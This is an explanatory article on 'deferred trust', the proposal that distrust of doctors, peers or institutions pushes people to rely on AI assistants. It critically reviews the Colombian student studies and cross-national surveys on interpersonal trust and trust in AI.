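# Deferred trust: how distrust of other people can lead to reliance on AI assistants

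## What is deferred trust, and how does it differ from over-reliance on AI?

Deferred trust is a proposed psychological process in which a person who distrusts human advisers, such as doctors, teachers or friends, turns instead to an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Two psychologists in Colombia, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, introduced the term in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), after a study of 55 students. Over-reliance is an older and broader idea. It means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to check it when a check was needed, whatever the reason.

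A hypothetical patient has felt exhausted for two months. Her doctor listens for a few minutes, puts it down to stress and sends her home. She thinks he has dismissed her. That evening she describes the same symptoms to an AI assistant, reads that an underactive thyroid can cause them, and decides to ask for a blood test. Many people now consult AI about their health. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health-policy organisation, in which 32 per cent of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. That figure includes people with other motives, such as cost or curiosity, so it doesn't measure distrust.

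### Trust, distrust and reliance

In most of this research, trust is an attitude. The usual definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) describe this as arguably the most popular definition, with more than 27,000 citations. Applied to advice, trust means being willing to accept what a source says despite the risk that it is wrong. The patient trusted her doctor if, on the morning of the appointment, she would have accepted "it's stress" as an answer.

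Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a quality of the source. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual trustworthiness, the qualities that make a source worth trusting, from perceived trustworthiness, the qualities people think it has. A brusque doctor may be an excellent diagnostician, but the patient sees the brusqueness. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right on the matter at hand. The matter at hand is important because an assistant could explain a laboratory report well and still be a poor judge of which chest pain needs an ambulance.

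Distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it involves a negative expectation. Someone meeting a new doctor has little trust in him yet, but no distrust either. The exhausted patient, by contrast, expects her doctor to be careless or biased with her. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) therefore treats trust and distrust as two related dimensions that can both be high at once, as when someone uses an AI system but double-checks part of its output. Few researchers measure them this way. The paper cites a review in which only 14 per cent of studies on appropriate trust in AI considered distrust.

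Both attitudes can rest on competence or on goodwill. Scholz and colleagues call these "can-do" beliefs, about whether the source is able to help me, and "will-do" beliefs, about whether it will use that ability honestly and in my interest. The two can differ for the same source. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) gives the example of trusting a party's competence while distrusting its integrity or fairness. The patient may think her doctor knows medicine but doesn't care about her, or that he is kind but his knowledge is out of date. Her reason for distrusting him should affect what she looks for next. If she doubts his knowledge, an assistant has to seem more knowledgeable than he is, but if she doubts his goodwill, it may be enough that a program has no other patients waiting and no apparent reason to dismiss her.

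Some philosophers object that nobody can trust an AI system in the goodwill sense, because it has no goodwill to offer, and that people merely rely on it as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that, even if this is right, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and the evidence suggests that they do. The same puzzle arose in Scholz and colleagues' questionnaire, where participants judged about 35 per cent of the questions on the benevolence and integrity of machines to be unanswerable, yet gave answers to them that were comparable to their answers to the others.

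Reliance means acting on a source's advice, whatever one feels about the source. The patient relies on the assistant when she asks for the blood test. Reliance doesn't always follow trust. People sometimes report trusting an AI system and then never use it. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. This is partly because people have other reasons to rely on something. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risks among them. The patient might consult the assistant only because it is available at eleven at night, when the surgery is closed.

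Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts both with appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. These definitions suit a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer. Outside it, they imply that a patient who accepts every answer without question has never over-relied, as long as the answers happen to be good. It makes sense to widen the term to include leaving advice unchecked when a check would be worth the trouble. For example, a blood test involves a needle and a few days' wait, but a missed illness can do far more harm.

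Tanatarova reports that a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that he put off treatment because of what ChatGPT told him and almost died as a result. If the allegation is true, this was over-reliance, whether or not he distrusted doctors.

### The proposal of November 2025

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas define deferred trust as a mechanism in which "distrust in human agents redirects reliance toward AI perceived as more neutral or competent". In their causal model, distrust of people may come from perceived bias, unreliability or a particular failure. This distrust starts a transfer process that raises trust in the AI, which makes the person more likely to choose it as a guide. The situation and individual differences, including how much the person knows about AI, strengthen or weaken these links.

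The person mainly redirects epistemic trust, the paper's term for trust in a source's competence and reliability. The paper contrasts this with social trust, which rests on benevolence, personal relationship and shared group membership. On this account, the patient asks the assistant what is wrong with her, and may well go to her sister for sympathy.

The middle step, from distrust of a person to trust in an AI assistant, is the least well supported. The paper links this step to trust transfer theory, according to which trust in something familiar can spread to something new. For example, a patient who trusts her hospital extends that trust to the app it recommends. In deferred trust, there is no trust in the doctor to transfer. A patient learns something about one doctor from a bad appointment but nothing about software, so her belief that the assistant is more neutral or more competent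 has to come from somewhere else. One possible source is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines are accurate and unbiased because they are machines. The paper also leaves unclear whether the process is a decision. Its discussion section calls the process a "deliberate cognitive transfer mechanism", but its conclusion suggests that trust in AI may often be "a reactive adaptation rather than a deliberate endorsement of machine reliability".

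Deferred trust describes why somebody turns to an assistant, whereas over-reliance means that accepting its advice, or not checking it, was a mistake. If the patient's doctor really was careless and her thyroid really is underactive, she shows deferred trust without over-reliance. The reverse is true of an accountant who trusts his colleagues but, in a hurry, copies a wrong figure from an assistant. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas treat over-reliance as a hazard that deferred trust may lead to. They worry that fluent, confident answers weaken epistemic vigilance, the habits by which people check whether a source and its claims deserve belief, and they call for safeguards to keep deferred trust from becoming uncritical deference.

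The term can still be confusing, because *A race to belief*, a second paper from the same month (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), describes users who "defer trust" to AI without sufficient critical scrutiny. That is close to over-reliance and doesn't involve distrust of people. The lack of scrutiny is also an inference from a study in which 102 students moved a slider between an AI and a human adviser for each of 30 imagined situations. In a decision-making model fitted to their choices and response times, evidence built up faster towards the AI on factual questions than towards people on social ones. But the students only picked an adviser and never received any advice, so they had nothing to scrutinise.

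### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Distrust of people leads to reliance on AI" contains at least three claims, and a study can support one of them without providing evidence for or against the others.

The most modest claim, relative preference, is that people who distrust human advisers choose the AI more often because the human options look worse to them. Suppose the patient's trust in the doctor fell from 8 out of 10 before the appointment to 3 after it, while her trust in the assistant stayed at 5. She now goes to the assistant first. To establish relative preference, a researcher needs data on which sources people choose and how much they trust the human advisers available to them.

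Raised trust in AI is a stronger claim, and it is the middle step in the causal chain. It means that the patient's rating of the assistant itself rises, say from 5 to 7, because of what happened with the doctor. Her rating could rise without changing what she does, since only the doctor can order the test and she may go back to him regardless. Researchers therefore need to ask the patient about the AI separately, ideally both before and after the disappointment, rather than rely on her choices alone. This distinction is easy to overlook in the 2025 study, where the students described as having higher trust in AI are a group that picked the AI more often.

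The third claim, that distrustful people check the AI's answers less, is the one that concerns over-reliance, and it does not follow from the other two. The patient might prefer the assistant, think better of it than she did last week, and still look up every statement on a hospital website, particularly if being let down has made her wary in general. People can also check less without distrusting other people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less, so a patient who had suspected her thyroid all along might read the reply less carefully just because she agrees with it.

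Testing this claim requires giving people answers with known errors and recording who accepts them and who looks further. The 2025 study collected only choices of adviser and ratings of prior trust, so it provides no evidence on whether people check the answers they get. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work on users who follow AI advice over expert recommendations, even when doing so goes against clear evidence and harms them and others. Finding out whether distrust of people makes this more likely would require giving trusting and distrustful people the same wrong answers.

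### The opposite expectation

There is good reason to expect the opposite of deferred trust, that a patient who distrusts other people would distrust AI assistants too. People differ in how far they expect others to be capable, honest and well-meaning, and psychologists treat this propensity to trust as a fairly stable trait. Scholz and colleagues propose that trust in automated technology builds on this general trust in people, adjusted by each person's own experience with machines.

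Their data point that way. Among 669 British adults who answered matching questions about humans and about automated technology in 2021, the two propensities correlated at r = .45. The two therefore share about a fifth of their variation (r² ≈ .20), which is enough to matter but leaves much room for other influences. Everett and colleagues note weaker correlations in Germany and Singapore. The British participants were thinking of robots, automated vehicles and AI systems in general, a year before ChatGPT existed. Attitudes to other people may affect trust in a conversational program more or less strongly than they affect trust in those technologies.

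A general disposition to trust conflicts with the claim of raised trust in AI, at least as a statement about distrustful people in general, because it implies that people who trust others less also trust AI less. It also suggests that distrustful people would check an assistant's answers more, since their suspicion extends to the assistant. But it is compatible with relative preference. Suppose a trusting neighbour rates the doctor at 8 and the assistant at 6, and the patient rates them at 2 and 4. The patient trusts both less than the neighbour does, as a general disposition implies, but still prefers the assistant.

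A correlation across people also doesn't show what happens within one person. The patient may generally trust people but have come to distrust one doctor after one appointment. A survey of general trust would classify her as trusting and would miss any rise in her opinion of the assistant that evening. Detecting that kind of shift requires an experiment that varies how a human adviser behaves, or a study that follows the same people over time.

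## What did the study that introduced the idea find?

In the study that introduced deferred trust, 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia chose whom they would turn to in each of 30 imagined situations. The researchers compared these choices with how much each student trusted different kinds of adviser. They didn't vary how any human adviser behaved or follow the students over time. Students who trusted people less tended to choose AI more, as deferred trust predicts. But this finding is fragile, because it comes from statistical models of three scenarios and of one grouping of the students, and the models of the three scenarios did little better than chance.

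### What the students chose

All 30 scenarios were questions beginning "What should I do". For each one, the student chose one of five advisers: an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Some questions were factual, such as the year the light bulb was invented. Many were personal or moral, such as how to tell your parents about bad grades or whether to report someone cheating in an exam. The students also filled in a questionnaire about their background, use of technology and existing trust in the advisers.

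The students chose adults most often, 571 times (35.05 per cent). They chose AI 461 times (28.29 per cent) and peers 25.29 per cent of the time. Voice assistants and priests together accounted for the remaining 11 per cent or so. Although the students chose AI slightly more often than peers, as a group they trusted it less. Their average trust ratings were 3.67 for adults, 3.58 for peers and 3.16 for AI.

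The kind of question explains much of this. The researchers used an algorithm to group scenarios with similar patterns of answers. In one group of nine mostly factual scenarios, the students chose AI 73.8 per cent of the time, which accounts for roughly 365 of the 461 times they chose it overall. In the other 21 scenarios, they chose it less than one time in ten. An algorithm that groups scenarios by their answers will tend to produce a group where AI is popular, so the high percentage alone isn't surprising. The more informative result is that the scenarios in this group mostly have similar content, with questions about dates and recipes rather than grades or revenge. A student's general attitude to people can't explain that pattern, because the same students answered all 30 questions.

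*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and use in other students, who thought aloud and gave interviews about answers from AI and from human experts. They trusted the experts more but relied on them less. They complained that AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Convenience should matter less in the Colombian study, where asking an imaginary priest took no more effort than asking an imaginary chatbot. But those students may well have answered by recalling what they usually do.

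### How the researchers linked distrust to choosing AI

To find out which students chose AI, the researchers built separate models for only three of the 30 scenarios, all ones where AI was the favourite. Going by the order of the list in the paper's appendix, the three questions were how to find out Shakira's exact name, how to make a chocolate cake, and whether cats see better than dogs in the dark.

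The researchers used XGBoost, a method that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. One tree might split the students by their level of trust in adults, then by age, and raise or lower the predicted chance of choosing AI for each resulting group. Each later tree is trained to reduce the remaining errors. The combined model can pick up complicated patterns, but with hundreds of trees, it is hard to see how much any one input matters.

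SHAP does that second task by dividing each prediction among the inputs. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction for a student and the model's average prediction. If a student's low trust in priests contributes +0.1, that rating raised the model's score for her choosing AI by 0.1. A plot of these contributions for all the students shows whether the predictions go up or down as trust rises.

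Lower trust in priests, peers and adults pushed the prediction towards AI, as did being younger and using technology less. The link with lower trust appeared in all three scenarios and was strongest in the one about chocolate cake, where the contribution of trust in adults ranged from −0.3 to 0.2.

Those numbers are hard to interpret without their unit. According to SHAP's documentation, the default unit for an XGBoost model of a yes-or-no outcome is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If the researchers kept the default, and about 81 per cent of students chose AI for the cake recipe (an estimate explained below), a contribution of 0.2 would raise a typical student's chance of choosing AI to about 84 per cent, and a contribution of −0.3 would lower it to about 76 per cent. The largest reported effect of distrusting adults would then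 be a difference of about eight percentage points in that chance.

### How well the models predicted

SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs, not how well it performs. For performance, the researchers cite average precision scores of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.87 for the three scenarios, which they call "strong performance".

To calculate average precision, researchers rank the students from most to least likely to choose AI, according to the model. For each student who did choose AI, they calculate the share of students up to that point in the list who chose it. The score is the average of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the expected score of a random ranking is the share of positive cases in the data. If one case in eleven is positive, a random ranking would score about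 0.09, and 0.87 would be excellent. If nearly everyone chose AI, a random ranking would score nearly 1.

In these three scenarios most students did choose AI, and the other published scores make it possible to estimate how many. Call the share who chose AI *p*. The researchers report accuracy (*A*, the share of all predictions that were right), precision (*P*, the share of "AI" predictions that were right) and recall (*R*, the share of actual AI choices that the model caught). By definition, these are related by

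*A* = 1 − *p* + *pR*(2 − 1/*P*).

For Shakira's name, *A* is 0.609, *P* is 0.806 and *R* is 0.679, which gives a *p* of about 0.81. The other two scenarios also give about 0.81. The published scores are averages over repeated tests, so the estimate could be off by a few points.

| Scenario | Estimated share choosing AI | Average precision | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakira's exact name | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.61 ± 0.18 |
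| Chocolate cake | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.54 ± 0.24 |
| Cats and dogs in the dark | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 ± 0.15 |

An average precision of 0.86 to 0.88 is a small improvement on the baseline of 0.81. The accuracy looks worse. The models were right 61 to 71 per cent of the time, whereas guessing "AI" for every student would have been right about 81 per cent of the time. The low accuracy may be partly deliberate, because researchers sometimes train a model to give extra weight to the rarer answer, even though this lowers overall accuracy.

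ROC-AUC is a fairer test here because it doesn't depend on how common each answer is. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen student who picked AI than to a randomly chosen student who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The three models averaged between 0.54 and 0.63, and the results varied widely from one test to another. For the chocolate cake model, the range within one standard deviation of the average was 0.30 to 0.78. That model predicted worst of the three, but it also had the strongest link between distrusting adults and choosing AI, which is the most striking association in the study.

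The small number of students who didn't choose AI may be part of the reason. If 81 per cent of 55 students chose it, only ten or eleven did not, so the model had few examples from which to learn what sets them apart. Some of them may not have preferred a person either. A student who would ask a voice assistant for Shakira's name counts as not choosing AI, although that answer is little evidence of trust in people such as priests.

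A model that predicts this badly can still produce a neat SHAP plot, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They trained XGBoost to predict a column of random numbers from 20 other columns of random numbers. With few examples to learn from, the model fitted the noise. SHAP correctly showed which columns the model's predictions depended on, even though none of them was related to the column being predicted. They also shuffled one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became on new data. By that measure, none of the 20 columns mattered. The same check could show whether trust in priests, peers or adults helps to predict the choices of students the model wasn't trained on.

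The researchers report that all nine links, one for each of three kinds of human adviser in each of three scenarios, went in the same direction. This is some evidence of a real pattern, because a few links would probably have gone the other way if the models had fitted only noise. But the nine results aren't independent, because the same 55 students supplied all of them, and a student who gives adults a low rating may well give priests a low one too.

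Even a reliable link wouldn't show that distrust causes people to choose AI. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues illustrate this with invented data about software subscriptions. Using XGBoost and SHAP, they find that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, although reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs and also renew more. Similarly, a student who spends a lot of time alone might rate her peers low and also be used to looking up recipes by herself, without either causing the other.

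### The students who chose AI most

The better evidence comes from a model that classified students rather than their choices in single scenarios. The researchers sorted the students into three groups by their choices across all 30 questions, then trained XGBoost to predict who belonged to the group that chose AI most. Low trust in priests, peers and adults was again associated with being in this group, as was a higher socioeconomic level. This time the predictions were clearly better than chance on average, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74 ± 0.13. Average precision was 0.80, compared with a baseline of about 0.58, calculated as before.

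The paper describes this group as having higher trust in AI, but its members differed only modestly from the other students. They chose AI 32.8 per cent of the time, or in about ten of the 30 scenarios, compared with an average of between eight and nine for all students. The estimated baseline also implies that the group contained more than half of the sample. The student groups were poorly separated, whereas factual and personal questions were much easier to tell apart. On the Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower when groups are compact and far apart, the student groups scored 2.06 and the scenario groups 0.81.

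A sample of 55 is also small for this kind of modelling. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, reviewed studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, and found that studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy (r = −.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size). One likely cause, which they reproduced in simulated data with no pattern in it, is choosing a model's inputs or settings using the same people on whom it is later tested. This inflates the score, especially in small samples. Keeping the test cases separate at every stage removes the bias. If the Colombian researchers didn't do this, the true figure is probably below 0.74.

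Still, the model of the student groups gives some reason to think that students who trusted people less chose AI somewhat more often. Even if a larger study confirmed this, it wouldn't show that those students trusted AI more.

### Choosing AI more without trusting it more

The students had to choose one guide each time, so any choice they took away from people had to go to a machine. The problem is clear in a simple model of choice, where a student gives each option a weight and her chance of choosing it is that weight divided by the total. For brevity, this example leaves out priests and voice assistants. If she gives adults a weight of 4, peers 3 and AI 3, she chooses AI 30 per cent of the time.

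Then some adults and friends let her down, and she halves their weights to 2 and 1.5. She now chooses AI with a probability of 3 out of 6.5, or 46 per cent, even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

Suppose instead that nobody let her down, but her weight for AI doubled from 3 to 6. Her chance of choosing it is then 6 out of 13, which is also 46 per cent. Because the choices are identical in the two cases, researchers could not tell them apart from choices alone, however many students took part. She could even choose AI more often while thinking less of it. If her disappointment with people makes her warier of everything, so that the human weights halve and AI's weight falls from 3 to 2, her chance of choosing AI still rises from 30 to 36 per cent.

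The study's limitations section describes the choice of a guide as "a clear behavioral indicator of trust-based decision-making". The choice shows which option a student preferred, but in this example the preference for AI grows whether her trust in it rises, stays the same or falls. Everett and colleagues ask researchers to be explicit about which sense of "trust" they mean. The finding about the 55 students concerns a trusting action, which they only imagined taking, so relative preference is enough to explain it.

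A study could avoid the problem by offering a choice between AI and something other than a person. For example, a student who wants to bake a cake could choose between an AI and a cookbook. Her opinion of the adults she knows shouldn't affect that choice unless it has also changed her opinion of AI or cookbooks. The trust ratings are useful too, because a student can rate AI highly without rating anyone else lower. Deferred trust is about differences between people, so the average ratings of 3.67 for adults and 3.16 for AI don't show whether it occurred. That depends on whether the students who gave people the lowest ratings gave AI the highest.

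The study also could not measure over-reliance, because the students never received any advice. Several scenarios involved questions with no clear wrong answer, such as whether God exists or what the best food in the world is. Where there was a definite answer, choosing AI may have been sensible. For example, a student who distrusted priests and chose ChatGPT to find out Shakira's full name probably picked the better source.

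The scenarios that matter most for deferred trust may be those where few students chose AI. Distrust of the adults around her would give a student an obvious reason to ask AI whether to tell someone that a relative is mistreating her, but not to ask it for a cake recipe. If AI got less than a tenth of the choices in such sensitive scenarios, only about five students picked it in a typical one, which is too few to fit a useful model. A single analysis of all the choices, accounting for differences between students and between scenarios, would make better use of the data.

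### The follow-up with 102 students

In their second study, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas focused on the difference between factual and personal questions. They recruited 102 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, with an average age of about 19. They used the same 30 scenarios but now gave students two options, an AI and a human. Each student answered with a slider from 0 (complete preference for the AI) to 100 (complete preference for the human), and the software recorded how long each answer took.

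The researchers analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how quickly they choose it. The model represents a decision as a point that moves between two boundaries, in this case a lower one for the AI and an upper one for the human. In each small step of time, *dt*, the point moves by *v* × *dt* plus some random noise, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary. Four quantities describe the process:

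- the drift rate, *v*, is how fast the point moves on average and in which direction;
- the boundary separation, *a*, reflects caution, because a wider gap takes longer to cross;
- the starting point, *z*, is the position before any evidence comes in, where 0.5 is exactly halfway;
- the non-decision time, *t*, covers everything else, such as reading the question and moving the slider.

Researchers can therefore use the model to distinguish between several reasons for choosing an AI. A student might lean towards the AI before she considers the question, which would move the starting point. Or she might start out neutral and find the question better suited to the AI, which would change the drift rate.

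The results support the second explanation. The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions, towards the AI, and 0.70 for social ones, towards the human. The starting point was 0.52 for both, almost exactly in the middle, and caution differed only a little (2.94 for factual questions and 3.37 for social ones). Drift towards the AI was strongest for the question about Shakira's name (−2.47), followed by those about the year of the light bulb and the best time to go to the beach. Drift towards a human was strongest for the question about a student who felt happy and wondered whether to talk to someone about it.

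The exact numbers are less certain than this overall pattern. The model assumes that reading time doesn't differ systematically between scenarios, but some questions are much longer than others. The one about a relative's bad behaviour, for example, takes longer to read than the one about Shakira. The model would count that extra time as slower drift or greater caution, so decisions in favour of the AI could appear faster partly because the questions were shorter.

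The students also largely agreed with one another. For each of 93 students with usable data, the researchers correlated the slider positions with the scenarios' drift rates. The correlation averaged .74 and was positive for 91 of the students. The researchers take this as confirmation that the drift rate measures trust from moment to moment. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model had estimated the drift rates partly from which side of the slider the students chose. But each scenario had one drift rate for everybody, so the correlation does show how closely individual students followed the common pattern. Squaring .74 suggests that about half of the variation in a typical student's answers followed the group's pattern.

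Distrust of people could therefore still influence the other half, or shift all of a student's answers in one direction. The follow-up reports no test of either possibility. The questionnaire covered the students' existing trust in AI and in humans, but the published model doesn't include that trust as a variable and only allows for general differences between students and between scenarios. The average starting point could be 0.52 even if distrustful students started well toward the AI's side and trusting students started equally far toward the other.

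The same method could test this directly if the researchers added each student's trust in people as a predictor of both the starting point and the drift rate. If distrust moved the starting point towards the AI, distrustful students would lean that way whatever the question. If it changed the drift rate only for personal questions, it would matter mainly where students usually prefer a human. Either result would still be about preference between the two, because moving the slider towards the AI also moves it away from the human.

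## Do people who trust others less trust AI more?

When researchers ask the same people about both, those who trust others less usually trust AI slightly less too, or about as much as everyone else. Two findings show the opposite pattern. In an American experiment on content moderation, people who distrusted others trusted an AI's decisions more. In a comparison of 38 countries, people trusted AI more in places where they trusted each other less.

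Surveys avoid the main weakness of the 55-student study because people rate AI on its own scale, so a high rating can't simply reflect a low opinion of the alternatives. But a survey taken at one point in time can't show that anyone's opinion of AI rose because another person let them down.

### Evidence for a link between distrust and trust in AI

Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, looked for the traits that make people welcome or resent a machine as a content moderator, deciding which social media posts to flag or remove. According to Penn State's announcement of the results, *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, the researchers told 676 people in the United States that they were helping to test a new moderation system. Each participant read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then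 saw one of four posts and learned whether the system had flagged it. The researchers attributed the decision to an AI, a human or both together. Participants then answered questions about their trust in AI, their tendency to distrust others, their politics and their experience with technology.

People who trusted others less trusted the AI's classification more. The researchers attribute this to the machine heuristic, meaning that these participants tended to think of machines as accurate, objective and free of ideological bias. Experienced users of technology trusted AI moderators less because they thought machines miss the nuances of human language. Conservatives trusted AI moderation more than other participants did. The researchers suggest this may come from distrust of the mainstream media and social media companies.

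This is better evidence than the students' choices, because participants rated the AI itself. The strength of the link is less clear, because Penn State quotes Sundar on a "systematic pattern" but gives no figure. In a sample of 676, even a correlation of .08 would be statistically significant, although it would account for less than 1 per cent of the differences between people. Even with the distrustful participants included, people did not trust machines more overall. *When AI moderates online content*, which describes an experiment with the same number of participants and a matching design, reports that people trusted AI moderation just as much as human moderation.

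Moderation is also an unusual job because moderators have power over what other people can say, and users often accuse them of political bias. Someone who suspects that bias has a clear reason to want a machine to moderate, but that reason doesn't apply to asking a machine for medical or marriage advice.

The country comparison, *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), combines two existing surveys. Its data on trust in people come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Its data on trust in AI come from a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Across the 38 countries that the researchers could match, those with lower trust in people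 tended to have higher trust in AI (r = −0.346, p = 0.033). The correlation was slightly stronger (−0.406, p = 0.011) using Spearman's method, which compares only the countries' rank order and so gives less weight to extreme cases.

A correlation of −0.346 means that trust in people accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between countries in trust in AI. The correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only 38 countries. By the standard formula, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.60 (a strong relationship) to −0.03 (almost none). The paper interprets the result as support for a "substitution hypothesis", the idea that AI compensates for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy.

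### Evidence that the two kinds of trust go together

In most surveys that measured both attitudes in the same people, those who trusted others more also tended to trust AI slightly more. The strongest link was among the British adults described earlier, whose propensities to trust people and automated technology correlated at .45. Montag and colleagues (2024) found weaker positive links in samples of 535 people in Singapore and 954 in Germany. The two attitudes shared between 4 and 10 per cent of their variation, equivalent to correlations of about .20 to .32, and the link was stronger in Singapore.

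These correlations allow for many exceptions. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, a correlation of .20 means that about 56 per cent of the more trusting half of the population are also in the half that trusts AI more, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link. Many distrustful Germans must therefore think well of AI, though a slightly smaller share than among trusting Germans.

Among 90 young men in China, trust in other people and trust in AI were almost unrelated. The men answered eight personality-test questions about trust in other people. They also rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" from 0 to 10, along with eight products that included Siri, a self-driving car and several humanlike robots. This result doesn't really conflict with the German one, because 90 people are too few to establish whether the two kinds of trust are related. If the true correlation were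 .20, a study of this size would get a statistically significant result slightly less than half the time.

The way people fill in questionnaires may account for some of the positive correlations. Someone who tends to agree with statements, or to choose numbers near the top of a scale, will give both people and AI high ratings. This problem is probably worse when the questions about people and machines have matching wording, as they did in the British survey. A true correlation of zero, or even a slightly negative one, could therefore show up as a small positive one. It would take a much larger bias to hide a strong tendency for distrustful people to trust AI more.

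It also matters which people the questions are about. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) compared trust in AI with trust in intimate, intermediate and distant groups of people in China and the United States. In both countries, participants trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant others, who are mostly strangers. General questions about whether other people can be trusted are also largely about strangers. A woman who answers that most people can't be trusted may still trust her sister and her doctor completely, in which case she has no distrust of her own advisers that could lead her to rely on AI.

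### Trust in governments and companies

Companies make AI assistants and governments regulate them, and the evidence suggests that people who distrust these institutions see AI as one more of their products rather than as a way around them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a survey in Taiwan in which people with little trust in government and commercial institutions also trusted AI less. The review describes the same pattern in broader cross-national work.

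Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) provide a more direct test in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, because they asked about two assistants with different relationships to the same government. They surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a domestic AI product, such as DeepSeek, and a foreign one, such as ChatGPT. Participants rated their trust in each assistant's competence and reliability, their emotional trust in it, which included their willingness to share feelings with it, and their trust in government institutions. The researchers suggested that people with little institutional trust would be drawn to the apparent independence of foreign models. If so, these people should trust the foreign assistant more than others do.

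People who trust others less rated AI lower. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average institutional trust, and all scores are out of 5.

| Type of trust | Assistant | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| Competence and reliability | ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Emotional trust | DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
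| Emotional trust | ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

People with low institutional trust have less trust in both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but the difference is larger for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's advantage shrinks or disappears among them. Someone who looked only at the gap between the assistants could mistake this for a shift of trust towards ChatGPT. Across both assistants, institutional trust correlated at .28 with trust in the assistants' competence and at .22 with emotional trust.

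The correlations may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI. Many of the questions about institutions were about the government's handling of AI, such as whether the officials responsible for it are trustworthy, and people who are excited about AI may approve of a government that promotes it. The sample also left out anyone who avoided either kind of assistant, so the people who trusted AI least are probably missing.

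The widest survey is in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses answers from 11,259 users of AI and other smart technology on six continents. The researchers asked participants whether new technologies had helped them feel close to the people who mattered to them, but not whether they trusted other people. In all twelve countries, participants who felt this closeness more strongly also trusted AI more, even after the researchers adjusted for their attitudes to AI, their confidence in learning to use it and their social background. A difference of one standard deviation in this feeling went with a difference in trust in AI that ranged from 0.19 standard deviations in Italy to 0.40 in Poland.

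This doesn't fit well with the idea that people who admire AI have turned away from others, but the evidence is only indirect. A participant could feel close to her friends through technology and still distrust everyone else, or she might simply like technology, both for connecting with people and for getting answers.

### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public involvement in decisions about AI, runs the Global Dialogues series of international surveys. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". That sounds like deferred trust on a global scale. In *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, the organisation suggests that trust may be shifting from democratic institutions to algorithms in a way that has few recent parallels, but adds that it is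 too early to tell.

But the participants behind the 58 per cent don't seem to have compared chatbots with elected officials. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the researchers asked how much people trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives separate results from the fourth round, in which 58 per cent of about 1,050 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do the same. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) words the finding the same way. So 58 per cent is almost certainly the share who trusted their chatbot, whether or not they trusted it more than elected officials. When the researchers asked for a comparison, 37 or 38 per cent, depending on the report, agreed that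 AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

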